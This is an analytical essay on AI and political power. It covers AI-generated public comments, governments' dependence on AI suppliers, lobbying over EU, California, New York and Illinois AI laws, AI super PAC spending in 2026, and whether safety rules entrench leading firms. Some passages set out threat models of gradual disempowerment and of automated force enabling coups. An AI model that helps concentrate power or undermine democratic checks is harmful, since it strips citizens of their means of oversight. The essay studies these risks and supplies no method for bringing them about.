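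Many of those comments repeated the same phrases, which made them easy to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, and submitted them through the federal website. They made up more than half of all comments received. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

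In June 2025, Southern California's air-quality board narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails against them. The *Los Angeles Times* later reported that a consultant had generated the emails with an AI-powered platform. When the agency's staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the emails. The staff contacted too few people to show how many emails were sent without the named sender's consent, and board members may have had other reasons to vote no.

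American agencies are supposed to judge comments by their content, not their number, so a million copies of one complaint should achieve little, while a thousand different technical objections could do more. Such objections are the material used in what Wagner calls information capture, and AI makes them easy to produce. Agencies can use AI to sort and summarise the comments they receive, but they must then check that the summaries omit nothing important, and a court may ask them to prove it.

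Ordinary people can also use these tools. In the earlier example of a rule that costs each person a dollar, learning about it took more than a dollar's worth of time. An AI assistant that read every proposed rule and explained it for a cent would remove that obstacle, but Olson's free-rider problem would remain, because well-informed people could still leave the campaigning to others.

### When the state rents its expertise

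Governments have long learned about industries from the companies they regulate. With AI, they may also depend on those companies to do government work. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for about a dollar a year. The low price saves taxpayers money at first, but an agency that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its systems around one product will find it expensive to switch when the price goes up.

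A supplier can sometimes overrule a government that depends on it. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink and had no good substitute.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US Defense Department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department called the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court. The government evidently had a great deal of power over its supplier, partly because it could turn to rivals such as OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the department almost at once. But the department allowed itself up to six months to phase out Anthropic's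 models, which suggests that it could not stop using them immediately.

The dispute also suggests that a government's dependence on suppliers can sometimes benefit the public. A company that refuses a government's request may be protecting its profits, or it may be the only body preventing an abuse. But whether a company refuses depends on who runs it, and voters cannot replace those people.

Dependence harms oversight most when a regulator must rely on a developer to explain how dangerous the developer's own systems are. Governments can reduce this dependence by hiring experts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, employs several of Hackenburg's collaborators. Davidson and colleagues warn that if one developer pulled far ahead, nobody outside it would have the skill to check its systems, and the army might have no other supplier.

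### How the changes could reinforce one another

Suppose AI companies supply a third of a government's revenue. The government will hesitate to impose a rule that might shrink those companies or drive them away, even if they never lobby. This is structural power in Lindblom's sense, and it grows with the share of revenue the companies supply. If the government also relies on the companies for expertise, it will have more trouble judging whether their warnings about a new rule are true. Weaker rules could increase the companies' profits, some of which could pay for AI systems that argue their case to the public.

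Lost tax revenue and automated force could also worsen each other's effects. Oman's rulers shared their oil wealth because they feared a revolt, but rulers with reliable automated police would have less reason to fear one. Davidson and colleagues also suggest that a leader who no longer needs prosperous taxpayers will leave citizens with less power to resist a coup.

If AI replaced most jobs, a government could tax companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. They think redistribution on this scale would move the problem from the economy to politics instead of solving it. That seems too pessimistic if the income is protected by law in a working democracy, but right if a ruler could withdraw it from opponents.

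These connections affect how likely the whole scenario is. If it needed four independent steps, each with a 70% chance, it would have a 24% chance of happening. Mutual reinforcement would raise that figure, because one step would make the next more likely. But other connections would lower it. People who lose their jobs to AI while their votes still have influence are likely to use those votes against the companies responsible, and a president who fears a powerful company may break it up. Kulveit and colleagues describe the reinforcing connections in detail but don't estimate their strength, so we can't tell from their paper which effects would be stronger.

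### Votes, property and time

The simplest reply is that citizens would keep their votes and property even if nobody needed their work. A majority could vote to tax AI profits, and people who owned shares in AI companies would gain as wages fell. Votes are the stronger protection because everyone has an equal vote, while the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Most people would therefore receive little from shares unless governments spread ownership more widely. But votes protect people only while officials, courts and soldiers respect election results.

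Another reply is that the tools that help the powerful also help their challengers. Journalists can search leaked documents faster, small parties can write better campaigns, and a citizen without a lawyer can find out which rule an official has broken. This argument is most convincing for tools that anyone can buy, and weaker for surveillance, which needs access to cameras and records, and for military systems, which governments will not sell to their challengers.

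The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most general reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between what AI can do in a laboratory and what organisations have adopted. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults said they used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

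AI has improved greatly since that survey, but their argument is about how fast organisations change, and governments would still have to rewrite procurement rules and retrain armies to use better models. If they are right, the coup scenarios are much less convincing, since courts and legislatures would have years to react before automated units became common. Slow adoption is a weaker objection to Kulveit and colleagues, who never assumed a sudden jump. A government could replace its staff with AI over thirty years, with a good reason for each decision, and still end up needing few of its citizens. But the slower pace would give those citizens time to notice, and to act while the government still needed their taxes and work.

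## How far have AI companies shaped the rules written for them?

AI companies have helped weaken or delay several laws written for them, but they have also lost important fights, and they often oppose one another. The record is short because lawmakers began writing rules for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT) only around 2022, and officials have enforced few of them so far. Showing that companies got an outcome they lobbied for does not establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, which also requires evidence that the lobbying moved policy away from the public interest.

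### What experts and journalists report

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers how the industry influences American AI policy. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, none with anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

Fifteen interviews mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think matter. For example, companies warn that regulation would let China win, or offer their own voluntary safety policies as a model for the law. Thirteen interviews mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, and ten mentioned industry funding of academic research. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue with officials about technical details because the companies have the advantage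 there. Only four interviews named donations as an important channel, though the industry's methods have changed quickly since the interviews.

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using regulation against their competitors. Together they named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably disagree about which outcomes count as capture. Wei and colleagues warn that accusations of capture can be premature while lawmakers are still debating the rules. Their counts show which channels of influence the experts noticed, but a channel that many people notice may have little effect.

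Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of influence in 100 news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances. Apart from efforts to shape public debate, the most common instances involved companies ignoring existing laws, such as those on copyright and privacy, or interpreting them in disputed ways.

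Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their results also depend heavily on which articles they chose. Twenty-five came from a collection that experts built while discussing capture, and 75 were Reuters reports from periods around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters reports. Identifying the mechanisms also took a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and before they discussed their answers, they agreed fully on the mechanisms in 21 articles, partly in 44, and not at all in 35.

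Some of the mechanisms, such as a company publicly complaining that a rule is unfair, may not change any rule. The list is a useful guide to where capture might be found, but the 249 instances are not a count of captured decisions. That number alone does not support the researchers' conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency.

### Written comments and lobbying budgets

If companies overwhelm regulators with technical material, as Wagner fears, their written comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI, and used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

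Businesses cited fewer sources than almost every other group. In comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Businesses relied mostly on websites, while universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited over three times as many legal sources as businesses, which suggests that firms may leave legal arguments to their associations. Self-citation was common in every group, but 38 of the 779 commenters accounted for 55% of all self-citations, and only ten of those 38 were businesses.

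This is evidence against the idea that companies dominate the public record through superior research, but it is weaker evidence against Wagner's argument. She worried about volume, and the comparison holds length constant, so it would miss the advantage of a company that submits a hundred pages when a charity can manage five. Tran and colleagues also could not test whether the comments changed anything, because many of the proposals have not led to a rule. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may answer a comment mainly to protect themselves in court.

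Companies can also make their case more privately, through lobbyists and meetings with officials. Industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023, according to a count by the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite. That year, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

Federal filings show that the newer companies have quickly increased their lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose over the same years from $280,000 to $720,000 and then to a little over $3 million. Meta reported about $26 million in 2025, but this covers all its lobbying, on subjects from taxes to children's safety. Full-year figures for 2026 are not due until January 2027.

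These are small sums for such large companies. OpenAI spent roughly 0.02% of its 2025 revenue of about $13 billion on federal lobbying, not far from the 0.01% that Cowgill and colleagues found among American companies that lobby. But the filings leave out lobbying in Brussels and state capitals, and executives' donations to political campaigns. According to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a single political group in 2026, more than eight times what the company reported spending on federal lobbying in all of 2025.

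### Europe's general-purpose rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by how people would use them and said almost nothing about general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that lawmakers added separate rules for these models later in the negotiations. Developers wanted most of the duties to fall on the businesses that used their models. *TIME* later reported that OpenAI sent EU officials a paper in 2022 arguing that GPT-3, then its best-known language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for binding duties on developers.

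In November 2023, with the negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing those duties with codes of conduct, at first without penalties. France had a promising developer, Mistral, whose advisers and shareholders included Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022. Two of the experts Wei interviewed brought up his case independently. O was known in office as a critic of the technology industry, but he then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted Mistral. Another expert described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing power threshold at which a model counts as advanced.

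The companies lobbied with limited success. Under the deal reached that December, every developer must have a policy for respecting copyright, and most must document their models in detail. If a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, its developer must also assess and reduce serious risks. Developers of open-source models below that threshold are exempt from some of the paperwork. Mistral clearly meant to change the rules, but the French government had its own reasons for wanting a national AI champion, and the final law did not fully exempt Mistral.

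The Act left much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that each stage of drafting weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Companies that sign the final version, published in July 2025, must always assess four kinds of risk, including help with making biological weapons and loss of control over a model, but have more discretion over risks to fundamental rights.

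The code comes closest of any episode in this history to passing the test for capture. The Act's definition of "systemic risk" includes harm to fundamental rights, which gives a standard for judging the code. Companies pressed for a narrower code, and the drafters narrowed it. But there is no good evidence that they would have decided otherwise without that pressure. They may have thought that violations of rights depend mainly on how people use a model, which other parts of the Act cover. The companies also disagreed about the result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

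The industry had a clearer success with the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the Commission proposed a delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. The member states gave final approval on 29 June 2026. The high-risk rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, instead of August 2026 or August 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, in force since August 2025, stayed in place.

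The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was true, and it would have been a good reason even if no company had asked for more time. But companies help write those standards, and one of Wei's interviewees suggested that some firms might be deliberately slowing the work. One person's suspicion does not establish this, but if it were true, the industry would have created the problem that justified the delay, and the case for capture would be much stronger.

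### California and New York

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a safety bill for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and pay for independent audits. It would also have allowed the state's attorney general to sue developers for failing to take reasonable care.

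Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes. In August legislators dropped a proposed new state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI, supported it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered the most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky ways.

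The veto gave most of the large developers what they had asked for, but it's hard to show that they caused it. Prominent academics, start-up founders and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in 2025 he signed a narrower law by Wiener, SB 53. Large developers must now publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but they don't have to pay for independent audits. The expert group had recommended transparency, so the weaker law could reflect the group's advice, the companies' pressure or both.

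New York's RAISE Act offers a better comparison because the legislature passed a strong version before the governor weakened it. Assembly member Alex Bores, a former software engineer, sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

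Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for the next six months. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But developers must still report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

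The RAISE Act's maximum fines fell by 90% after an intense lobbying campaign, so it's reasonable to think the lobbying had some effect. But Hochul also had a public reason for the changes, which was to spare companies from following two different sets of rules. To call this capture, a critic would have to show that the stronger version was better for the public and that Hochul wouldn't have insisted on the changes without the lobbying. Judging by the public record on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, lobbying probably helped weaken AI legislation in California and New York, but it didn't stop either state from passing a law.

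### The attempt to override the states

A single federal law could override, or pre-empt, all the state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued against it in the *New York Times*, and many state attorneys general and Republican governors also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, a clear defeat for the companies that had lobbied for it.

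Supporters tried again that autumn by seeking to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to look for ways to withhold some federal grants from states with burdensome ones. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state AI regulation, but a president can't repeal state laws, so it gave supporters much less than they had asked Congress for.

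On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Each company promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it and it cannot override a state law, but it may still influence legislation. One expert told Wei that voluntary commitments like those the companies made in 2023 essentially set the agenda for regulation, because lawmakers tend to start from what companies already do.

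The accord alone doesn't show regulatory capture, since nobody knows what binding rule, if any, it replaced. When Americans voted that November, the two sides were still arguing over whether Congress should pass a national law that would override state laws.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

In August 2025 investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These political committees may spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate the spending with candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal rules and says it has $140 million in pledges. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a very large fund and using it to punish opponents and reward friends in both parties.

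A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stricter rules. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a non-profit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go towards elections. The AI industry therefore funded both sides, so neither network can claim to represent all of it.

Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight over Alex Bores, who ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June 2026. The result is weak evidence that money defeated him, because his allies spent almost twice as much as his opponents, even if it looks like a warning to other legislators who write AI laws.

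Winning also created problems for Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman withdrew a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. Meanwhile, public anger over data centres and jobs was growing. Sledge found from Federal Election Commission (FEC) records that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* likewise reports that after the primaries both networks largely stopped supporting candidates directly.

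Leading the Future made one large exception when it and a closely linked committee backed Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two other Republicans whom the network supported in close House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom it had backed in the primaries, held a competitive seat in Florida.

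### Why the totals differ

News reports give very different totals for this spending, mostly because they count different things. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* repeats figures from TechCrunch, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's analysis of the FEC records.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
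| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News |
| $7.4 million | Leading the Future, general election up to 26 October | Bot Mutiny |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, the whole election | NDTV Profit |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries | Sledge |
| More than $63 million | Public First, the whole election, by its own count | NDTV Profit |

Leading the Future's spending on primaries and on the general election up to 26 October adds up to $34.8 million, about $19 million less than its reported total. Spending in the last week could account for some of the gap, as could spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million it spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. If the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries and Leading the Future spent $27.4 million of that, Public First spent about $23 million,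 which leaves about $40 million of its own total to account for. Campaign groups often include issue advertising, staff costs and gifts to other committees in their election totals, while the FEC's figures for direct spending include only money used to support or oppose particular federal candidates.

The figures for Graham differ in the same way. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports more than $2 million from American Mission, the network's Republican committee. TechCrunch's figure of $4.8 million also includes money from the linked committee, Building the Future. NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million, which may be an earlier figure.

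Even the official records may be incomplete. Sledge found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules.

### Why wins do not measure influence

Leading the Future, the industry-funded group, backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 of them won, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First, which favors regulation, backed 17, and ten won. These win rates, 85% and 59%, don't by themselves show that the industry's money was more effective.

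But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 each had a 97.5% chance of winning without the network's money, and the other eight had even odds, an average of 43 would win without it. These odds are invented, but they show that the 41 wins could easily have happened anyway. Public First's win rate might likewise be lower only because it chose harder races.

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. This seems to contradict Leading the Future's 41 wins. The claim could cover all the candidates only if the two networks backed few Republicans, but it more likely describes a smaller group, such as the Republicans they supported in the general election. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, WIRED similarly found that most of Leading the Future's candidates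 in competitive races lost.

Super PACs also look less successful when their results are measured by money instead of candidates. Molly White, a writer who tracks political spending by the crypto and AI industries, looked at 88 congressional seats where super PACs in those industries had spent money on primaries. According to White's *Election results*, the spending achieved its aim in 80 of the seats, or 91%, but only 72% of the money had gone to the winning side. The percentages differ because groups spend small amounts on likely winners and large amounts on difficult races.

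A winning candidate also may not vote as a donor would like. Donalds won in Florida and backed state AI regulations that Leading the Future's funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". The network may have hoped only for access to politicians, which the evidence on donations suggests it can expect.

A win rate also misses politicians who change course because they're afraid of becoming a target. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into leaving AI alone. If a state legislator saw what happened to Bores and dropped a bill, no election result would show it. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare the bills legislators introduced before and after the race, both in states where the threat was more credible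 and in states where it was less credible.

The election probably also frightened politicians away from siding with AI companies. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Wiener won a seat in Congress with Public First's help, as did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. These results fit Culpepper's argument that business loses its advantage once the public starts paying attention. Congress may still not pass strict rules. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so the industry's allies could block a bill with only 41 senators. But most bills to override state laws would also need 60 votes, which helps protect the laws in California and New York.

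## Does safety regulation entrench the leading AI companies?

Opponents of AI safety laws often argue that the laws will help the companies they are meant to restrain. Large developers can afford lawyers, testers and auditors more easily than small ones can. If the small ones leave the market, the leaders will face less competition and have more money to spend on political influence. This argument combines two ideas that economists published in 1983.

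### Rules that cost rivals more

Steven Salop and David Scheffman pointed out in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from a rule that raises costs for every firm, including itself, if the market price rises by more than its own average cost does.

Whether a safety rule helps a leading AI company depends on how much competition it faces from firms that the rule doesn't burden. Suppose a rule costs the leader $10 million a year, or $1 for each of its 10 million subscribers, and costs a rival with one million subscribers $5 million, or $5 each. If the rival must charge $5 more to stay in business, and the leader can do the same without losing customers, the leader collects an extra $50 million and gains $40 million after covering the cost of the rule. But if a free alternative limits the price rise to 60 cents, the leader collects only $6 million more and loses $4 million overall.

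In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company claimed that large mine operators and the miners' union had conspired to impose high wages across the industry. The large mines were more mechanised, so higher wages hurt them less. The US Supreme Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not break antitrust law, even when the aim is to eliminate competition. American antitrust law therefore does little to stop a company from lobbying for a rule because it will hurt a rival.

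The other idea comes from the economist Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers also wanted the bans, because the bans removed their legal competition for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or agree on anything.

Commercial influence often shows in the details of a rule. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to remove sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, but this requirement also protected eastern mines, whose coal was high in sulphur, from competition from cleaner western coal.

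### Two different charges against AI safety

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to license powerful AI models. The magazine Reason said his motives might be altruistic, but OpenAI could also gain by helping to set the standards for everyone else. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also supported licensing and compared it to a driving test. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition on moral grounds while bootleggers profited from it. The comparison doesn't show whether the advocates are right about the danger, because the bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether alcohol was harmful.

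*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, argues that if rules keep full versions of the most capable models inside a few companies, those companies will have far more power than anyone who can use the models only through a restricted service, and will know more than the governments trying to regulate them. However, a company may keep its best models to itself for commercial reasons, so avoiding such rules would not guarantee wide access.

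In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Metcalf warns that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, his reasons include the technical complexity of AI, the high stakes and the small number of leading firms. He finds several proposed remedies insufficient or poorly developed. His reasons are good grounds to expect attempts at capture, but they don't show that any particular safety law has been captured.

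Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, proposes avoiding the problem by passing few new laws for new technologies. He argues that organised industries shape such laws, and that courts can handle most harms with the general law on fraud, negligence and contracts. Passing fewer new laws would give companies fewer chances to write their own rules. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, which is a serious weakness if the harm could be disastrous.

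In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) make almost the opposite charge, that companies use safety and privacy technology to escape or weaken regulation. For example, federated learning trains a model on users' own devices, so the developer never collects the data in one place. In 2021 Google told EU officials that, for some systems, methods like this would make it impossible to show that the data met the draft AI Act's requirements or to give regulators direct access to the data.

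Companies can also use safety research to influence future laws. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against making California's SB 1047 too prescriptive too early, partly because of the "nascency" of the science of testing AI models. Meanwhile, the leading developers were publishing voluntary policies based on the same kind of tests. Yew and Judge compare this use of safety research to backburning, in which firefighters start a controlled fire to stop a wild one. They do not claim that safety technologies fail to protect people. Amodei's argument could have served Anthropic's interests and still been correct, since the tests were new.

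We would expect leading companies to welcome strict rules that small rivals can't afford if Howard and the R Street Institute are right, but to offer voluntary measures and resist binding ones if Yew and Judge are right. So far, the record and the worries about weak rules that experts shared with Wei and colleagues both fit Yew and Judge's account better.

### What happened after Europe's privacy law

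Few duties under AI safety laws have been in force long enough for anyone to measure their effect on competition. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted how organisations use personal data since May 2018.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), recorded which outside technology companies more than 27,000 websites used before and after that date for jobs such as showing advertisements and counting visitors. The average website cut its use of these suppliers by about 15%, and websites were most likely to drop small suppliers. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17% on a standard index, the sum of the squares of their market shares. Four suppliers with 25% each would score 2,500. If two grew to 35% and the other two shrank to 15%, the score would rise 16% to 2,900.

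Much of the increase came from the growing relative shares of suppliers owned by Google and Facebook. The overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. The study counted connections between websites and suppliers, so it does not measure how much money any supplier gained. Christian Peukert and colleagues (2022), who followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months, also found that Google's position strengthened relative to other suppliers.

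The law seems to have hurt new products as well. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR drove out about a third of the apps and halved the rate at which new ones appeared. Some of those apps may have made money by misusing data, in which case losing them was partly the purpose of the law.

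These studies are good evidence that a well-meant rule can favour large companies, at least for a while. Google and Facebook had lobbied to weaken the GDPR, so a company may gain even from a rule it opposed. But the GDPR, unlike recent American AI laws, covers organisations of almost every size, with few exceptions for small ones.

### Who has to comply in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law goes further than the California and New York laws because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

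The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an Illinois General Assembly bill, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its expensive duties apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, pay for an annual audit, regularly give the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, and share the cost of running the scheme. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028.

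A smaller developer above the computing threshold has much less to do. It must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The Act's main fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains only models below the threshold has no duties under the Act.

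The threshold largely prevents the law from raising small rivals' costs. If compliance cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be half the revenue of a company earning $10 million, but the Act does not make such a company pay it. A company just above the threshold would pay 1% of its revenue, while OpenAI would have paid about 0.04% of its 2025 revenue. Larger companies above the threshold therefore keep some advantage, though a cost of 1% of revenue is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford to train a frontier model.

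Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold based on the model will gradually cover smaller firms as models once at the frontier become ordinary. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, therefore propose regulating large developers instead of particular models. The Illinois revenue test partly takes this approach.

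The Act's audit rules leave more room for the leading companies to protect themselves. A developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope the developer will hire it again next year. The developer can forbid the auditor from copying or removing documents, and can redact the copy of the report it sends the state. The audit covers whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so the developer also writes much of the standard.

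An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects their honesty. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and rechecked part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things together, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement. AI companies also have reputations to protect, but few outsiders can check an AI audit as easily as a pollution reading.

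SB 315 leaves existing legal claims against developers in place but gives private citizens no new right to sue over violations of the Act. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would protect developers from liability for critical harms, even those caused by carelessness, as long as they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and met conditions that include publishing a safety protocol.

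### Who verifies the verifiers in California

California took a different approach. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed. SB 813 sets up a system for the state to recognise organisations that can assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

The general idea has roots in the industry. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued that governments were too slow and short of money to keep up with AI. They wanted governments to oversee private regulators, which would compete to supervise AI companies. Competition could encourage better methods, but it could also reward the regulator that scrutinized companies least.

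An early version of SB 813 would have let approved private bodies certify AI models, according to the legislature's summaries of each version, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Ball's paper similarly proposed that developers accept private oversight in return for protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

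Suppose certification costs $1 million a year and reduces what a developer can expect to pay in lawsuits by 40%. A company with expected payments of $50 million a year would save $20 million, while one with expected payments of $500,000 would save only $200,000, which is less than certification costs. A small company might still want certification if a single lawsuit could bankrupt it. The advantage to large companies might be justified if certification prevented enough injuries, but that would require a demanding certifier.

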